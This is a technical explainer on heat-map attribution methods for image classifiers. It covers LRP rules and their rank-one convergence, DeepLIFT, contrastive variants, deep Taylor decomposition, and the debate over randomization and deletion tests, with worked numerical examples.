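Every factor in the z⁺-rule is zero or positive, so the backward pass multiplies the starting score by a chain of non-negative matrices. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, such a chain approaches a rank-one matrix. The columns of a rank-one matrix are all multiples of one vector, so multiplying the matrix by any starting score gives a multiple of that vector. The final layers can then change only the scale and sign of the map, and the scale disappears when software adjusts the colours for display.

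### How two starting points merge

Suppose every layer has two units and the same matrix, with columns $(0.8, 0.2)$ and $(0.3, 0.7)$. The first upper unit passes 80% of its relevance to the first lower unit and 20% to the second. The second upper unit passes 30% to the first lower unit and 70% to the second. Class A starts with all its relevance on the first unit, and class B starts with all its relevance on the second.

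| Layers passed | Scores for class A | Scores for class B | Difference in first score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.45, 0.55) | 0.25 |
| 3 | (0.65, 0.35) | (0.525, 0.475) | 0.125 |
| 10 | (0.6004, 0.3996) | (0.5994, 0.4006) | 0.001 |

Both classes approach $(0.6, 0.4)$, which the matrix leaves unchanged. The matrix for $n$ layers is

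$$\begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0.3\\ 0.2 & 0.7\end{pmatrix}^n=\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.6\\ 0.4 & 0.4\end{pmatrix}+0.5^n\begin{pmatrix}0.4 & -0.6\\ -0.4 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first term has rank one and gives the same result for both classes. Only the second term distinguishes them, and it halves at each layer.

The difference halves because the columns overlap. Both upper units send at least 0.3 of their relevance to the first lower unit and at least 0.2 to the second, so half of the relevance is distributed the same way whichever unit it came from. Only the other half can differ between classes. A skip connection, which copies a layer's input past the layer, makes the difference shrink more slowly. If half the relevance took such a path at every layer, the difference would shrink by a quarter per layer, and about 6% would remain after ten layers.

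In a real network, each layer has its own matrix, and the matrices depend on the image, so the final map still varies from image to image. Sixt and colleagues describe geometrically how the map depends on the layers. The columns of the matrix nearest the input span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces those columns with positive combinations of them, which lie inside the cone, so each further layer narrows it. The lower layers therefore fix the cone's position, and the upper layers can only change the map's direction within the narrow cone that remains. This is why the maps mostly show low-level structure, such as edges.

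The theorem applies to an infinite chain whose matrices approach a limit, provided that no column of the limit is zero and no two columns are at right angles. Non-negative columns are at right angles only when they have no nonzero entries in the same position, as when two units draw on separate parts of the layer below. Dense layers meet these conditions. A convolution with a 1 × 1 kernel never mixes image locations, so its chain converges only within each location. Larger kernels overlap and connect the locations gradually.

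Convergence in an infinite chain is weak evidence of convergence in a network with 16 layers, so Sixt and colleagues also simulated random chains of matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16, treating each convolution as if its kernel were 1 × 1. Chains of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, even when half the entries were zero. After seven multiplications, the columns pointed in the same direction to within the computer's rounding error.

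### Negative entries and the z-rule

The z-rule also conserves relevance, so conservation alone can't cause the convergence. If each layer's matrix has the columns $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(1.5, -0.5)$, which both sum to one, the difference between class A and class B changes sign at each layer but never shrinks. A negative entry can take a column out of the cone. The z-rule equals gradient × input in a ReLU network, so Sixt and colleagues count it among the gradient methods, whose chains do not converge in their experiments.

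Negative entries don't always prevent convergence, however. When a unit receives contributions of both signs, the αβ-rule passes down β units of negative relevance for every α units of positive relevance. The ratio is 0 for the z⁺-rule, 0.5 for the popular setting α = 2, β = 1, and 0.8 for α = 5, β = 4. Sixt and colleagues found that the popular setting still converges. With α = 5, β = 4, the rule converges less on VGG-16 but considerably on ResNet-50, and its maps are noisier. They did not measure the γ-rule, but it approaches the z⁺-rule as γ grows, so a large γ should cause the same problem.

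Patterns can converge without being non-negative. In each layer of VGG-16, PatternNet's patterns favour one direction, with the sixfold ratio of singular values described earlier. If the favoured directions of successive layers lined up perfectly, a ratio of 6 would become 36 after two layers and 216 after three. A map that has converged to a single direction cannot show how the evidence for two classes differs, although Sixt and colleagues concede that a method for recovering the signal might be meant to converge to a single signal direction.

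The case against PatternAttribution is empirical, because the argument about singular values doesn't apply once each pattern is multiplied by its weights. Sixt and colleagues instead measured how well the favoured directions of neighbouring layers line up. Combining neighbouring layers reduced the ratio of the first two singular values for the weights alone, but raised it in some layers for the weights times patterns. That increase supports convergence but doesn't prove it. All these measurements used one set of patterns, and patterns estimated from other images, or with a different formula for the average input, might behave differently.

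### How DeepLIFT keeps the signs together

DeepLIFT passes back multipliers, which measure the change in the output per unit of change in an activation from its value on the reference input. The version that Sixt and colleagues analysed keeps two multipliers for each unit, $m^+$ for increases above the reference and $m^-$ for decreases below it. With $w^- = \min(0, w)$, an input that lies above its reference gets

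$$m_i^+ = \sum_j \left(w_{ij}^+\, m_j^+ + w_{ij}^-\, m_j^-\right).$$

An increase that passes through a negative weight becomes a decrease in the unit above, so the formula uses that unit's multiplier for decreases. This mixes the two sets of multipliers at every layer, which prevents convergence.

In the small network from the first section, the output is $h_1 - h_2$. With a reference of $(0, 0)$, the inputs $(1, 2)$ have multipliers −1 and 1.5. Multiplying these by the differences from the reference gives scores of $(-1, 3)$, the same as gradient × input. If we keep only positive weights in the formula for increases, $h_2$ drops out because its weight to the output is negative. The scores then become $(1, 2)$, the same one-to-two split that the z⁺-rule gives.

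Sixt and colleagues tested this change on full networks. They separated the two chains so that one contained only positive weights and the other only negative ones. The product of two non-positive matrices is non-negative, so by their theory both chains should converge. The altered DeepLIFT was among the fastest methods to converge.

In the saturated example from the first section, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, DeepLIFT's score for $x$ depends on the reference. With a reference of 0, the input to the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the ReLU's multiplier is 0.5. The change of 2 in $x$ then gets a score of 1, the full change in $f$. With a reference of 1.5, the score would be 0, because $f$ is 1 at both points. A DeepLIFT map therefore describes the change in output from a particular reference, which the user has to choose.

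### Measurements on three networks

To measure convergence, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a chosen layer with two random vectors and passed both back through the network. At each lower layer, they computed the cosine similarity between the two resulting vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. They used 200 validation images with five random draws each, for a total of 1,000 paths. They tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network trained on CIFAR-10 with four convolutional and two dense layers.

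| Method | Behaviour of the random starts |
| --- | --- |
| z-rule, DeepLIFT | no convergence |
| αβ-rule, α = 5, β = 4 | weaker convergence on VGG-16, considerable on ResNet-50 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | cosine similarity of at least 0.99 |
| PatternAttribution | at least 0.99, more slowly but still exponentially |
| z⁺-rule, PatternNet, DeepLIFT without mixing | fastest convergence |

Even in the six-layer network, the median similarity for the z⁺-rule was above 0.999999. Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and RectGrad also lost the difference between starting vectors, but their backward passes are not linear, so the matrix theorem doesn't explain their results.

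Users want to explain classes rather than random vectors, so Sixt and colleagues also compared the map for an image's correct class with the map for a random class. They measured similarity with SSIM, an index that compares brightness, contrast and structure patch by patch and equals 1 for identical images. Methods that converged scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. This is the most damaging result for the z⁺-rule because it comes from an intact, trained network and concerns a choice users actually make, which is the class to explain.

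The randomisation test separated the methods into the same two groups. When Sixt and colleagues randomised VGG-16 from the last layer down, the maps of the converging methods stayed nearly the same even after some of the convolutional layers had been randomised. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of a z⁺ map, as expected if the upper layers can only scale the map by a positive or negative factor. The researchers therefore compared each map with the original and its inverse and reported the higher similarity.

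Gu, Yang and Tresp had already noticed in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) that LRP maps barely depend on the class. They applied the z⁺-rule above the first layer of AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. For each photograph, they made one map for each of the three most likely classes and one for a group of ten classes chosen at random from the top hundred. The four maps were almost identical. Gu, Yang and Tresp attributed this to the ReLU masks and pooling switches, which determine which units can receive relevance and stay the same whatever the class.

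Sixt and colleagues reject that explanation, and the z-rule is a counterexample to it. The z-rule passes relevance through the same active units and pooling switches, yet its maps change with the class. Masks limit where relevance can go, but they don't determine how much each location receives. The two-unit example has no masks, and its maps still converge.

Sixt and colleagues suggest several reasons why the problem wasn't noticed more widely. Nobody knows the correct map for a large network, so people may blame a strange map on the network instead of the attribution method. Pictures in the usual image collections mostly show one kind of object, so people rarely look for evidence of a second class. The final layers may also matter little in some applications. For example, maps for Alzheimer's disease can still be useful because low-level features of a brain scan predict the disease and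 the scan contains little conflicting evidence.

### Composite rules

The most common fix uses the z-rule in the dense layers and an αβ-rule in the convolutional layers. The dense layers then keep their negative relevance, and the map changes with the class. This is an improvement, but the convolutional part of the chain still converges.

Suppose a photograph shows a cat on the left and a dog on the right, and the convolutional chain gives 60% of each animal's relevance to its head and 40% to its body. For "cat", the dense layers might send 3 units of relevance to the left and 1 to the right. The cat's head and body then receive 1.8 and 1.2, and the dog's receive 0.6 and 0.4. For "dog", the dense layers send 1 unit to the left and 3 to the right. A reader can see which animal mattered, but for both classes each head scores 1.5 times as high as its body, even if the network recognises dogs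 by their bodies.

Sixt and colleagues saw this on VGG-16. When they randomised the network, the composite maps changed mostly in the strength of whole areas, while the fine structure stayed. Sixt and Landgraf explain that if the last convolutional layer has 8 × 8 locations, the layers above it can only rescale the map on an 8 × 8 grid. The details within each cell look like an explanation of the class but come from the lower layers.

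The repair works less well on ResNet-50. That network averages over all locations just before its only dense layer, so the gradient there is the same at every location. The last convolutional layers have only 7 × 7 locations, so a few 3 × 3 kernels are enough to mix relevance across them. Sixt and colleagues still found considerable convergence over the whole image.

### Contrastive rules

Gu and colleagues took another approach, contrastive LRP, which subtracts a second map from the one for the chosen class. The second map starts with the same total relevance, but for an opposite concept, such as "not zebra". They define the opposite either by spreading the relevance evenly over all other classes or by reversing the signs of the chosen class's weights in the last layer. In both cases they set negative differences to zero.

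On photographs with zebras and elephants, plain LRP marked both animals whichever class it was explaining, while the contrastive maps marked the correct one. Gu and colleagues also compared maps for eight units in VGG-16's first dense layer that were active on a picture of a toyshop. LRP gave nearly the same map for all eight, but the contrastive maps differed, showing that some units responded most to the toy lion, gorilla or panda. These backward passes skipped the upper dense layers, so the layers below were enough to make the plain maps look alike.

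Gu and colleagues ran a larger test on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They located the highest-scored pixel in each map for the correct class, replaced the 9 × 9 pixel patch around it with average values, and measured how far the activation of the class's output unit fell.

| Method | Fall on AlexNet | Fall on VGG-16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
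| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

On AlexNet, the contrastive versions improved on LRP by at least 25%, but on VGG-16 by only about 4% to 5%. Guided backpropagation did best on VGG-16, although its maps hardly depend on the class. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, so a method can do well on this test by finding that object, even if it can't distinguish it from another. The zebra and elephant pictures test class sensitivity better, but Gu and colleagues give only examples for them and no score.

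Sixt and colleagues object that subtraction leaves the convergence in place. In the two-unit example, the maps differ by only about 0.001 in each entry after ten layers. Subtracting B from A gives $(0.001, -0.001)$, and rescaling the positive part gives a clear map with all its relevance on the first input. The map is correct here, but it magnifies a thousandth of the original relevance.

With more than two units, the differences themselves can converge. Take three classes, each starting on its own unit, and a matrix with columns $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$, $(0.4, 0.4, 0.2)$ and $(0.1, 0.2, 0.7)$. After three layers, contrasting each of the first two classes with the average of the others gives

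- class 1: $(0.098, 0.025, -0.123)$
- class 2: $(0.046, 0.014, -0.060)$

With negative scores removed and the largest score scaled to 1, the maps are almost the same, $(1, 0.25, 0)$ and $(1, 0.31, 0)$, and class 2's highest score has moved to the first input. Subtraction removes the direction that all the maps share, but the differences then start to line up along a second direction. A contrastive map can therefore separate a zebra from an elephant but fail to separate similar classes. Gu and colleagues report that their maps for similar classes look similar, though this may also be because those classes share real evidence.

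Contrastive excitation backpropagation, an earlier method, subtracts in the last layer. It computes one z⁺ matrix from that layer's weights and another from the same weights with their signs reversed, and passes the difference down. Because the z⁺ steps below are linear, this gives the same result as passing both down and subtracting at the end. The method is therefore equivalent to the second version of contrastive LRP, apart from scaling and the removal of negative scores. Sixt and colleagues point out that in a network with more dense layers, its maps would again stop depending on the class.

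### Deep Taylor decomposition as a justification

Users of these rules often cite deep Taylor decomposition as a reason to trust them. The 2025 survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* still describes LRP as "supported by principled theoretical procedures". If the theory guaranteed good explanations, a rule derived from it would not ignore the final layers.

For one neuron, a simple rule divides the output among the inputs by multiplying each weight by the input's distance from a chosen root point. In a deep network, the relevance to be divided comes from the layers above and depends on the activations in a more complicated way. To keep the simple rules, Montavon and colleagues assume that a unit's relevance equals its activation times a positive constant. Gu and colleagues had criticised a stricter version, in which relevance equals activation, because it holds only at the last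 layer. Sixt and Landgraf add that the factor can be constant only near the current input, since a different input can lead to a completely different output.

How near the root point must be depends on the network's *linear regions*, which are connected sets of inputs over which a ReLU network has the same gradient. The first-order expansion that deep Taylor decomposition uses is exact within a region, but outside it the gradient may be very different and the error has no limit. Sixt and Landgraf prove that expanding one layer at a time doesn't enlarge the region from which a root point may come, even though one motive for working layer by layer was to avoid the network's tiny regions and noisy gradients.

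They then consider two kinds of root point. If the root points stay constant for small changes in a layer's input, the result is

$$R(x) = R(\tilde{x}) + \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde{x}),$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the root at the input layer. This is the gradient times the distance from a root, and with a root at zero where the relevance is also zero, it is gradient × input. The layer-by-layer expansion then adds nothing to the gradient it was supposed to improve on.

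If the root points move with the input, the scores depend on how fast they move. Suppose a chain has one unit per layer, the hidden activation is $a = x$, and the output equals $a$. At $x = 2$, the root is at 1 in both layers. The relevance of the hidden unit is its distance from its root, $2 - 1 = 1$. The score of $x$ is the rate at which this relevance changes with $x$, multiplied by the distance of $x$ from its own root. If the hidden root stays at 1, the relevance rises by 1 for each unit of $x$, and $x$ gets a score of $1 \times (2 - 1) = 1$. If the hidden root instead rises by 3 for each unit of $x$, the relevance falls by 2, and $x$ gets a score of $-2 \times (2 - 1) = -2$.

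Both cases have the same root points, input and network. They differ only in how the hidden root would move, which the theory doesn't restrict. With several inputs, one can choose a different movement for each and obtain any map. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory can justify the z⁺-rule only in the sense that it can justify every other rule.

Smoother activation functions would remove the boundaries between linear regions. But the expansion of each layer contains a derivative of the expansion above it, so a network with $n$ layers would require derivatives of order $n$, and nobody knows how such a chain of derivatives would behave.

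Sixt and Landgraf also checked where the root points lie in practice. They built a random network with three layers, ten inputs and ten units in each hidden layer, and gave it the non-positive biases that Montavon and colleagues recommend. For 1,000 random inputs, they computed the root points explicitly and compared the gradient there with the gradient at the input. Under the γ-rule with γ = 1, the two matched for only 38.7% of root points, although the theory requires them to match for all. Equal gradients are necessary but not sufficient for two points to lie in the same region, so the true share may be lower. In 13.85% of cases, the network's output at the root was identical to its output at the original input, so the comparison explained none of the output. The other rules they tested also fell short of 100%.

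Sixt and Landgraf needed only one counterexample to refute the claim that the rules follow from the expansion, but an untrained network this small doesn't show how often the expansion fails in VGG-16. They expect the problem to be worse in deeper networks because the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth.

An LRP rule can give useful maps even without a valid derivation. But given these findings, researchers need tests to show that a map is reliable, or another way to justify the root point, such as estimating it from data as PatternAttribution does.

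*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) offers another theoretical basis for both deep Taylor decomposition and DeepLIFT, describing them as ways of allocating the effects of single inputs and of their interactions. But its theorems for these two methods cover a single step, from a unit in one layer to the layer below. They can show that each step divides relevance sensibly, but not that a chain of steps preserves information from the final layers. The z⁺-rule loses that information when the steps are chained.

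Researchers continue to build on deep Taylor decomposition. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) uses it as background for a method that explains models combining several sensors. The paper lists the root point and the way the leftover bias term is divided among the inputs as design choices. This view of the theory is more modest and more accurate than the one Sixt and Landgraf criticize.

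### Replies from the developers of LRP

The developers of LRP knew about part of the problem before 2020. Sixt and Landgraf point to a 2018 review in which Montavon and two co-authors recommend using few dense layers, because relevance can otherwise lose its connection to the predicted concept. This fits the rank-one result, since dense layers mix relevance from everywhere. Sixt and colleagues had already measured convergence in a six-layer network when the developers of the CLEVR-XAI benchmark suggested, after 2020, that it might dominate only in networks with very many layers.

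*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller reply. It defends LRP with deletion tests and also argues that a good map should keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't either, so the grass should have a low score before and after randomisation. Skip connections preserve even more structure. When the researchers randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the new class scores still correlated with the old ones, because much of the signal had bypassed that layer.

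Both points are right, and they make a high similarity after randomization weaker evidence against a method. They do not explain why the maps for a cat and a dog should coincide in an unaltered network. The lower layers may respond to both animals while the last layer weights one positively and the other negatively for a given class. The VGG-16 experiment in the reply also combined the z-rule in the dense layers with a γ-rule in the convolutional layers, where γ fell from 1 to 0.01, instead of using the z⁺-rule throughout. The reply is therefore mostly a defence of composite rules, which everyone agrees are more sensitive to the class.

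Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, also analyze the matrices and derive limits on the size of the scores. For the αβ-rule, these limits do not depend on the size of the network's weights, while the limit for the gradient grows with the weights of every layer. They say this explains why LRP maps change so little in the randomization test.

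A limit on the size of the maps cannot explain why their shapes are similar. The maps $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both satisfy the limit for the z⁺-rule, since they are non-negative and sum to one, but they don't overlap at all. The limit is also very loose for α = 2 and β = 1, allowing scores in a 16-layer network to range over about 3.2 billion times the starting relevance. Rank-one convergence explains the similarity better because it concerns the direction of the map.

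In the 2025 paper, Binder and his two co-authors made randomly altered copies of 1,000 ImageNet images by adding noise or changing the colours. They averaged the attribution maps over 25, 50 or 100 copies and repeated this with a second set of copies. They then scaled each average to unit length and measured the distance between the two. On ResNet-50, the distance for the squared gradient was 2.1 to 3.1 times as large as for the z⁺-rule, but only 0.9 to 1.3 times as large as for the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1.

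The z⁺-rule's maps are more stable, which saves computing time when averaging them. Rank-one convergence would help produce this stability, because changes in the upper layers' activations would barely affect the map. So a user who sees the same z⁺ map for many altered copies of a photograph can't conclude that the network based each decision on the same evidence.

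## Two tests that rank the methods differently

Guided backpropagation and several LRP rules do poorly on one common test of heat maps and well on another. Binder and colleagues ran both tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In the randomization test, where less change counts as worse, the maps from these methods changed less than those from the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients (which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image). In the deletion test, guided backpropagation and the LRP rules did better than those three methods.

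### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the randomization test. It starts with a trained network and one image:

1. Compute the heat map for a class.
2. Replace the last layer's weights with random numbers and compute the map for the same class again.
3. Measure how similar the two maps are.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well, and repeat until no trained weights remain.

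A network's weights hold what it has learned, so an attribution map that stays the same when the weights are destroyed can't help anyone find out what the network learned or why it fails.

One of the similarity measures is SSIM, the index that Sixt and colleagues also used to compare maps for different classes. For matching patches of two maps A and B, write $m_A$ and $m_B$ for the mean scores, $v_A$ and $v_B$ for the variances, and $q$ for the covariance. Then

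$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{\delta_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{\delta_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2} \times \frac{\delta_2 + 2q}{\delta_2 + v_A + v_B}.$$

The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and structure. The small constants $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ keep the fractions stable when the other terms are near zero.

Adebayo and colleagues tested Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, by randomizing its layers in 17 steps, starting from the top. They also tested small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. The gradient maps changed clearly, and they judged that the maps from Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the activations of the last convolutional layer, did too. With gradient × input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several steps, but the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as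 the top layers were random. They reported that guided backpropagation showed "no change regardless of model degradation".

That last finding was partly due to a programming error. Sixt and colleagues got different maps and confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the guided maps identical when the early layers were randomised. Correct guided maps do change when those layers are randomised, which fits the earlier finding by Nie and colleagues that a random first layer blurs them. The result for the top of the network still holds. When Sixt and colleagues randomised only the last layer of VGG-16, the guided map stayed the same.

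In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains this test as a requirement that maps from a network trained on shuffled labels should not highlight whatever distinguishes the true classes. This requirement seems too strict for testing which features a network uses. A network that memorises digits on a black background can only use the digits, so a map that marks them may be correct.

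### Deleting the highlighted pixels

In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) developed the deletion test from a simpler test in the original LRP paper, which flipped single pixels in images with only two pixel values. The newer test requires choosing a patch size, a replacement and an order. Samek and colleagues divided each image into patches of 9 × 9 pixels and filled 100 of them, about 16% of the image, with random colour values, starting with the highest-scoring patch. They repeated the process ten times with new random values.

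Write $x^{(k)}$ for the image after $k$ replacements and $f$ for the score of the class that the network originally predicted. The result for one image is the average drop over all $L$ replacements,

$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\right),$$

which is larger if the score falls early. Only the order of the patches matters. A map could double all its scores, or misjudge everything outside the top 100 patches, and get the same result.

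The researchers used 5,040 images each from ImageNet and two collections of scenes, SUN397 and MIT Places. LRP did best on all three, followed by DeconvNet and then the gradient. On SUN397, the gradient did worse than a random order. The network for that experiment had been trained on MIT Places, and on images from that collection the gradient at first beat the random order. Samek and colleagues suggest that the gradient describes local variations of the function, which training had not shaped properly around the unfamiliar SUN397 images.

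### The reversal

Binder and colleagues tested ResNet-50 and two other image networks. They took the 30 patches with the highest average scores, each 8 or 15 pixels on a side, and replaced them with the same patches from a blurred copy of the image. This is a gentler replacement because it keeps the colours and removes only the texture. Replacing the patches ranked highest by guided backpropagation and several LRP variants lowered the probability of the class substantially more than replacing those ranked highest by the three gradient methods.

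Binder, Montavon, Müller and Samek all co-wrote the paper that introduced LRP and helped develop the deletion test, so they were defending their own method with their own test. Been Kim, who co-wrote the randomization paper, also had a stake, because she had helped create SmoothGrad, a gradient method that passes the randomization test.

Replacing patches with blurred versions may have favoured guided backpropagation. Blurring barely changes a smooth patch of sky but removes much of an edge, so a map that only marked strong edges would pick the patches that blurring changes most. Guided backpropagation's maps look much like the output of an edge detector. The comparison didn't include an ordinary edge detector, which would have shown how much of the method's advantage comes from marking edges.

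### Noise lowers the similarity

Binder and colleagues give four reasons to distrust the randomization ranking, the first being that noise can lower SSIM. If a method's maps before and after randomization have the same mean, a variance of 1 each and a covariance of 0.8, their SSIM is 0.8, ignoring the small constants. Adding unrelated noise with a variance of 3 to each map raises the variances to 4 but leaves the covariance at 0.8, so the SSIM falls to 0.2. The noisy maps are no more sensitive to the trained weights, but the test counts their lower SSIM as a far better score.

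Randomly generated maps would score even better. Binder and colleagues prove that, unless two maps have a negative covariance, their expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, and they prove similar results for rank correlation and squared distance. If each map's scores have a mean of zero and a mean square of 1, two unrelated maps have an expected squared distance of 2 per pixel. The gradient and integrated gradients came close to that value, possibly because gradients in deep ReLU networks vary across inputs in a way that statistically resembles noise.

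In the original experiment on Inception v3, the SSIM for Grad-CAM stayed in the same high range as the SSIM for guided backpropagation, although Adebayo and colleagues counted Grad-CAM as a pass and guided backpropagation as a failure. Grad-CAM maps are smooth, so they have little noise to lower the SSIM.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber et al., 2024) measured the effect of noise by averaging each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it with its randomised counterpart. The SSIM of the gradient methods rose strongly, while that of guided backpropagation and the z⁺-rule barely changed. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for roughly a tenth of the gap. Some noise may remain after averaging, but this result only weakly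 supports the idea that noise causes most of the gap.

"Noise" may also be the wrong word. The gradient is the exact slope of the function the network computes, so if it varies erratically from pixel to pixel, the network's response to tiny changes does too. The gradient may still be a poor predictor of the effect of replacing a whole patch, which is what deletion measures.

### Structure that survives random weights

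The other three reasons concern what the network keeps when its upper layers are randomized. As the last section described, features that the intact lower layers don't respond to should stay irrelevant. Binder and colleagues checked this by explaining the activations of layer 12 of VGG-16 with no classifier above it. A lake and a lawn were faint in the resulting attribution maps, and they stayed faint when the upper layers were random.

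The last section also mentioned skip connections, which carry part of the signal around a layer's weights. If the layers above are roughly linear, the output splits into two terms,

$$f(x) \approx A(x, \theta) + B(x),$$

and only $A$ depends on the random weights $\theta$. A method that treats sums consistently will give a map with the same two parts. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34 and split the LRP map this way, the part from the weighted path changed a great deal. The part from the skip connection hardly changed, and it was strong enough to keep the total map almost the same.

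The remaining argument applies to any ReLU network. Take a group of $n_L$ strongly active units and a group of $n_S$ weakly active ones, with the strong activations $K$ times as large. Connect them all to one unit above with random Gaussian weights of mean zero. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's total exceeds it is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(K\sqrt{n_L / n_S}\right).$$

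With $K = 5$, this is about 6% for groups of equal size and only 12% with four times as many weak units. Regions that strongly excite the lower layers therefore tend to dominate the output even when the layers above are random, and Binder and colleagues expect an accurate map to show this.

This argument applies to the size of a contribution but not its sign. A strongly active region should still stand out in a map of absolute values, but a random weight can flip the sign of its contribution. The proof that larger contributions receive larger scores also applies to gradient × input, so the argument can't by itself explain why gradient × input and LRP score so differently.

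All three arguments show that an accurate map should keep some similarity after randomisation, so the lowest SSIM isn't always the best. But they don't establish how much similarity to expect, so a user can't tell whether an SSIM of 0.9 reflects what the network kept or a map that doesn't depend on the network.

### The objection about the chosen class

As the last section explained, the arguments about preserved structure don't refute Sixt and colleagues' objection that z⁺ maps barely change with the chosen class. The argument about ignored features explains this for at most part of the image, since grass that excites no lower unit should be dark for every class.

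Noise matters here only for the gradient methods, where it would lower the SSIM between two maps even if both highlighted the same object. So the values of 0.4 to 0.8 that Sixt and colleagues found for the non-converging methods don't prove that those methods separate classes well. Rank-one convergence can explain the near-perfect similarity of the z⁺ maps, which noise would have reduced.

The deletion results don't resolve the objection either, because the usual test only uses explanations for the class the network predicts. A fairer test would use photographs with two animals, produce an explanation for each animal, and measure whether deleting the patches highlighted for one lowers its score more than the other's.

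### Signs and tasks

The randomization result for gradient × input depends largely on whether the researcher keeps the signs of the scores. Suppose a fifth of an image's pixels are white, with value 1, and the rest are black, with value 0, and we multiply the image by two unrelated sets of random Gaussian gradients. If we keep the signs, the expected correlation between the two products is zero. Taking absolute values raises it to about 0.58, because both products are then zero on the black pixels and positive on the white ones. Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar experiment with random vectors and concluded that the input's structure dominates the product, especially for sparse images like handwritten digits.

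Sundararajan and Taly, who co-invented integrated gradients, objected that their method passes the test if one compares signed maps. They are right about the signed scores, but many published heat maps show absolute values, and readers could still mistake the image's structure for evidence about the network.

Yona and Greenfeld argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of tasks confounded the results of the original experiments. If an image contains only one object, a trained and an untrained network may both respond to it because there is little else to respond to. According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), their revised test combines images so that they contain several objects or parts of objects, which gives a trained network something specific to select. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation pass this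 test. Kokhlikyan and colleagues similarly found in 2021 that the same method can do well or badly depending on the model and the task.

### A randomization test without similarity

Hedström and colleagues also propose a test that avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It sorts a map's scores into bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over the bins. If $\xi(e)$ is the entropy for the trained network and $\xi(\hat{e})$ the entropy after every layer has become random, the result is

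$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

The reasoning is that a random network's output is more uncertain, so its maps should be more disordered. Guided backpropagation moves above the gradient under this measure, but none of the ten methods tested is consistently best.

The new measure solves the problem with noise but has a serious flaw, because a histogram does not record where the scores are. If randomisation moved all the relevance from a bird to an empty corner of the picture but left the distribution of scores unchanged, the test would detect no change. A method could also pass if its map still showed the same bird after randomisation, only in more varied shades.

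Hedström and colleagues measured how well each test withstands small disturbances and responds to large ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. In all 16 combinations of task and methods, at least one of their two versions was more reliable than the original test. The highest score was 0.74, so they recommend against relying on any of the tests alone.

### What the replacement decides

Deletion also involves arbitrary choices, and the small network from the first section shows how much they can matter. With the input $(1, 2)$, the output is 2. The table gives the output after replacing one input with each of three values.

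| Replacement value | Output after replacing $x_1$ | Output after replacing $x_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

$x_1$ can appear to have no effect, to oppose the output or to support it, depending on the replacement value. A map does best by ranking $x_2$ first when the replacement is 0, but by ranking $x_1$ first when it is 2, because $x_2$ is already 2 and replacing it changes nothing.

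In a photograph, grey squares or random colours also produce images unlike any in the training data. A fall in the class score may come from the strange squares instead of the missing content. Samek and colleagues' explanation for the gradient's poor result on SUN397 therefore applies to their own test, since each replacement moves the image further from what the network has learned to handle. Binder and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but point out that deletion at least tests the trained network, while randomization tests networks that nobody would use.

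One solution is to train the network on inputs with missing parts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) does this with a language model called Steerling-8B. During training, a mask symbol hides a varying share of the words, from none to all, and the model learns to restore them. A researcher can then delete a word by masking it, which produces a kind of input the model was trained on. The method needs a model trained this way, so it doesn't help with an existing image classifier. A model that is good at restoring words may also infer the deleted word from its neighbours, so a word that mattered could appear unimportant.

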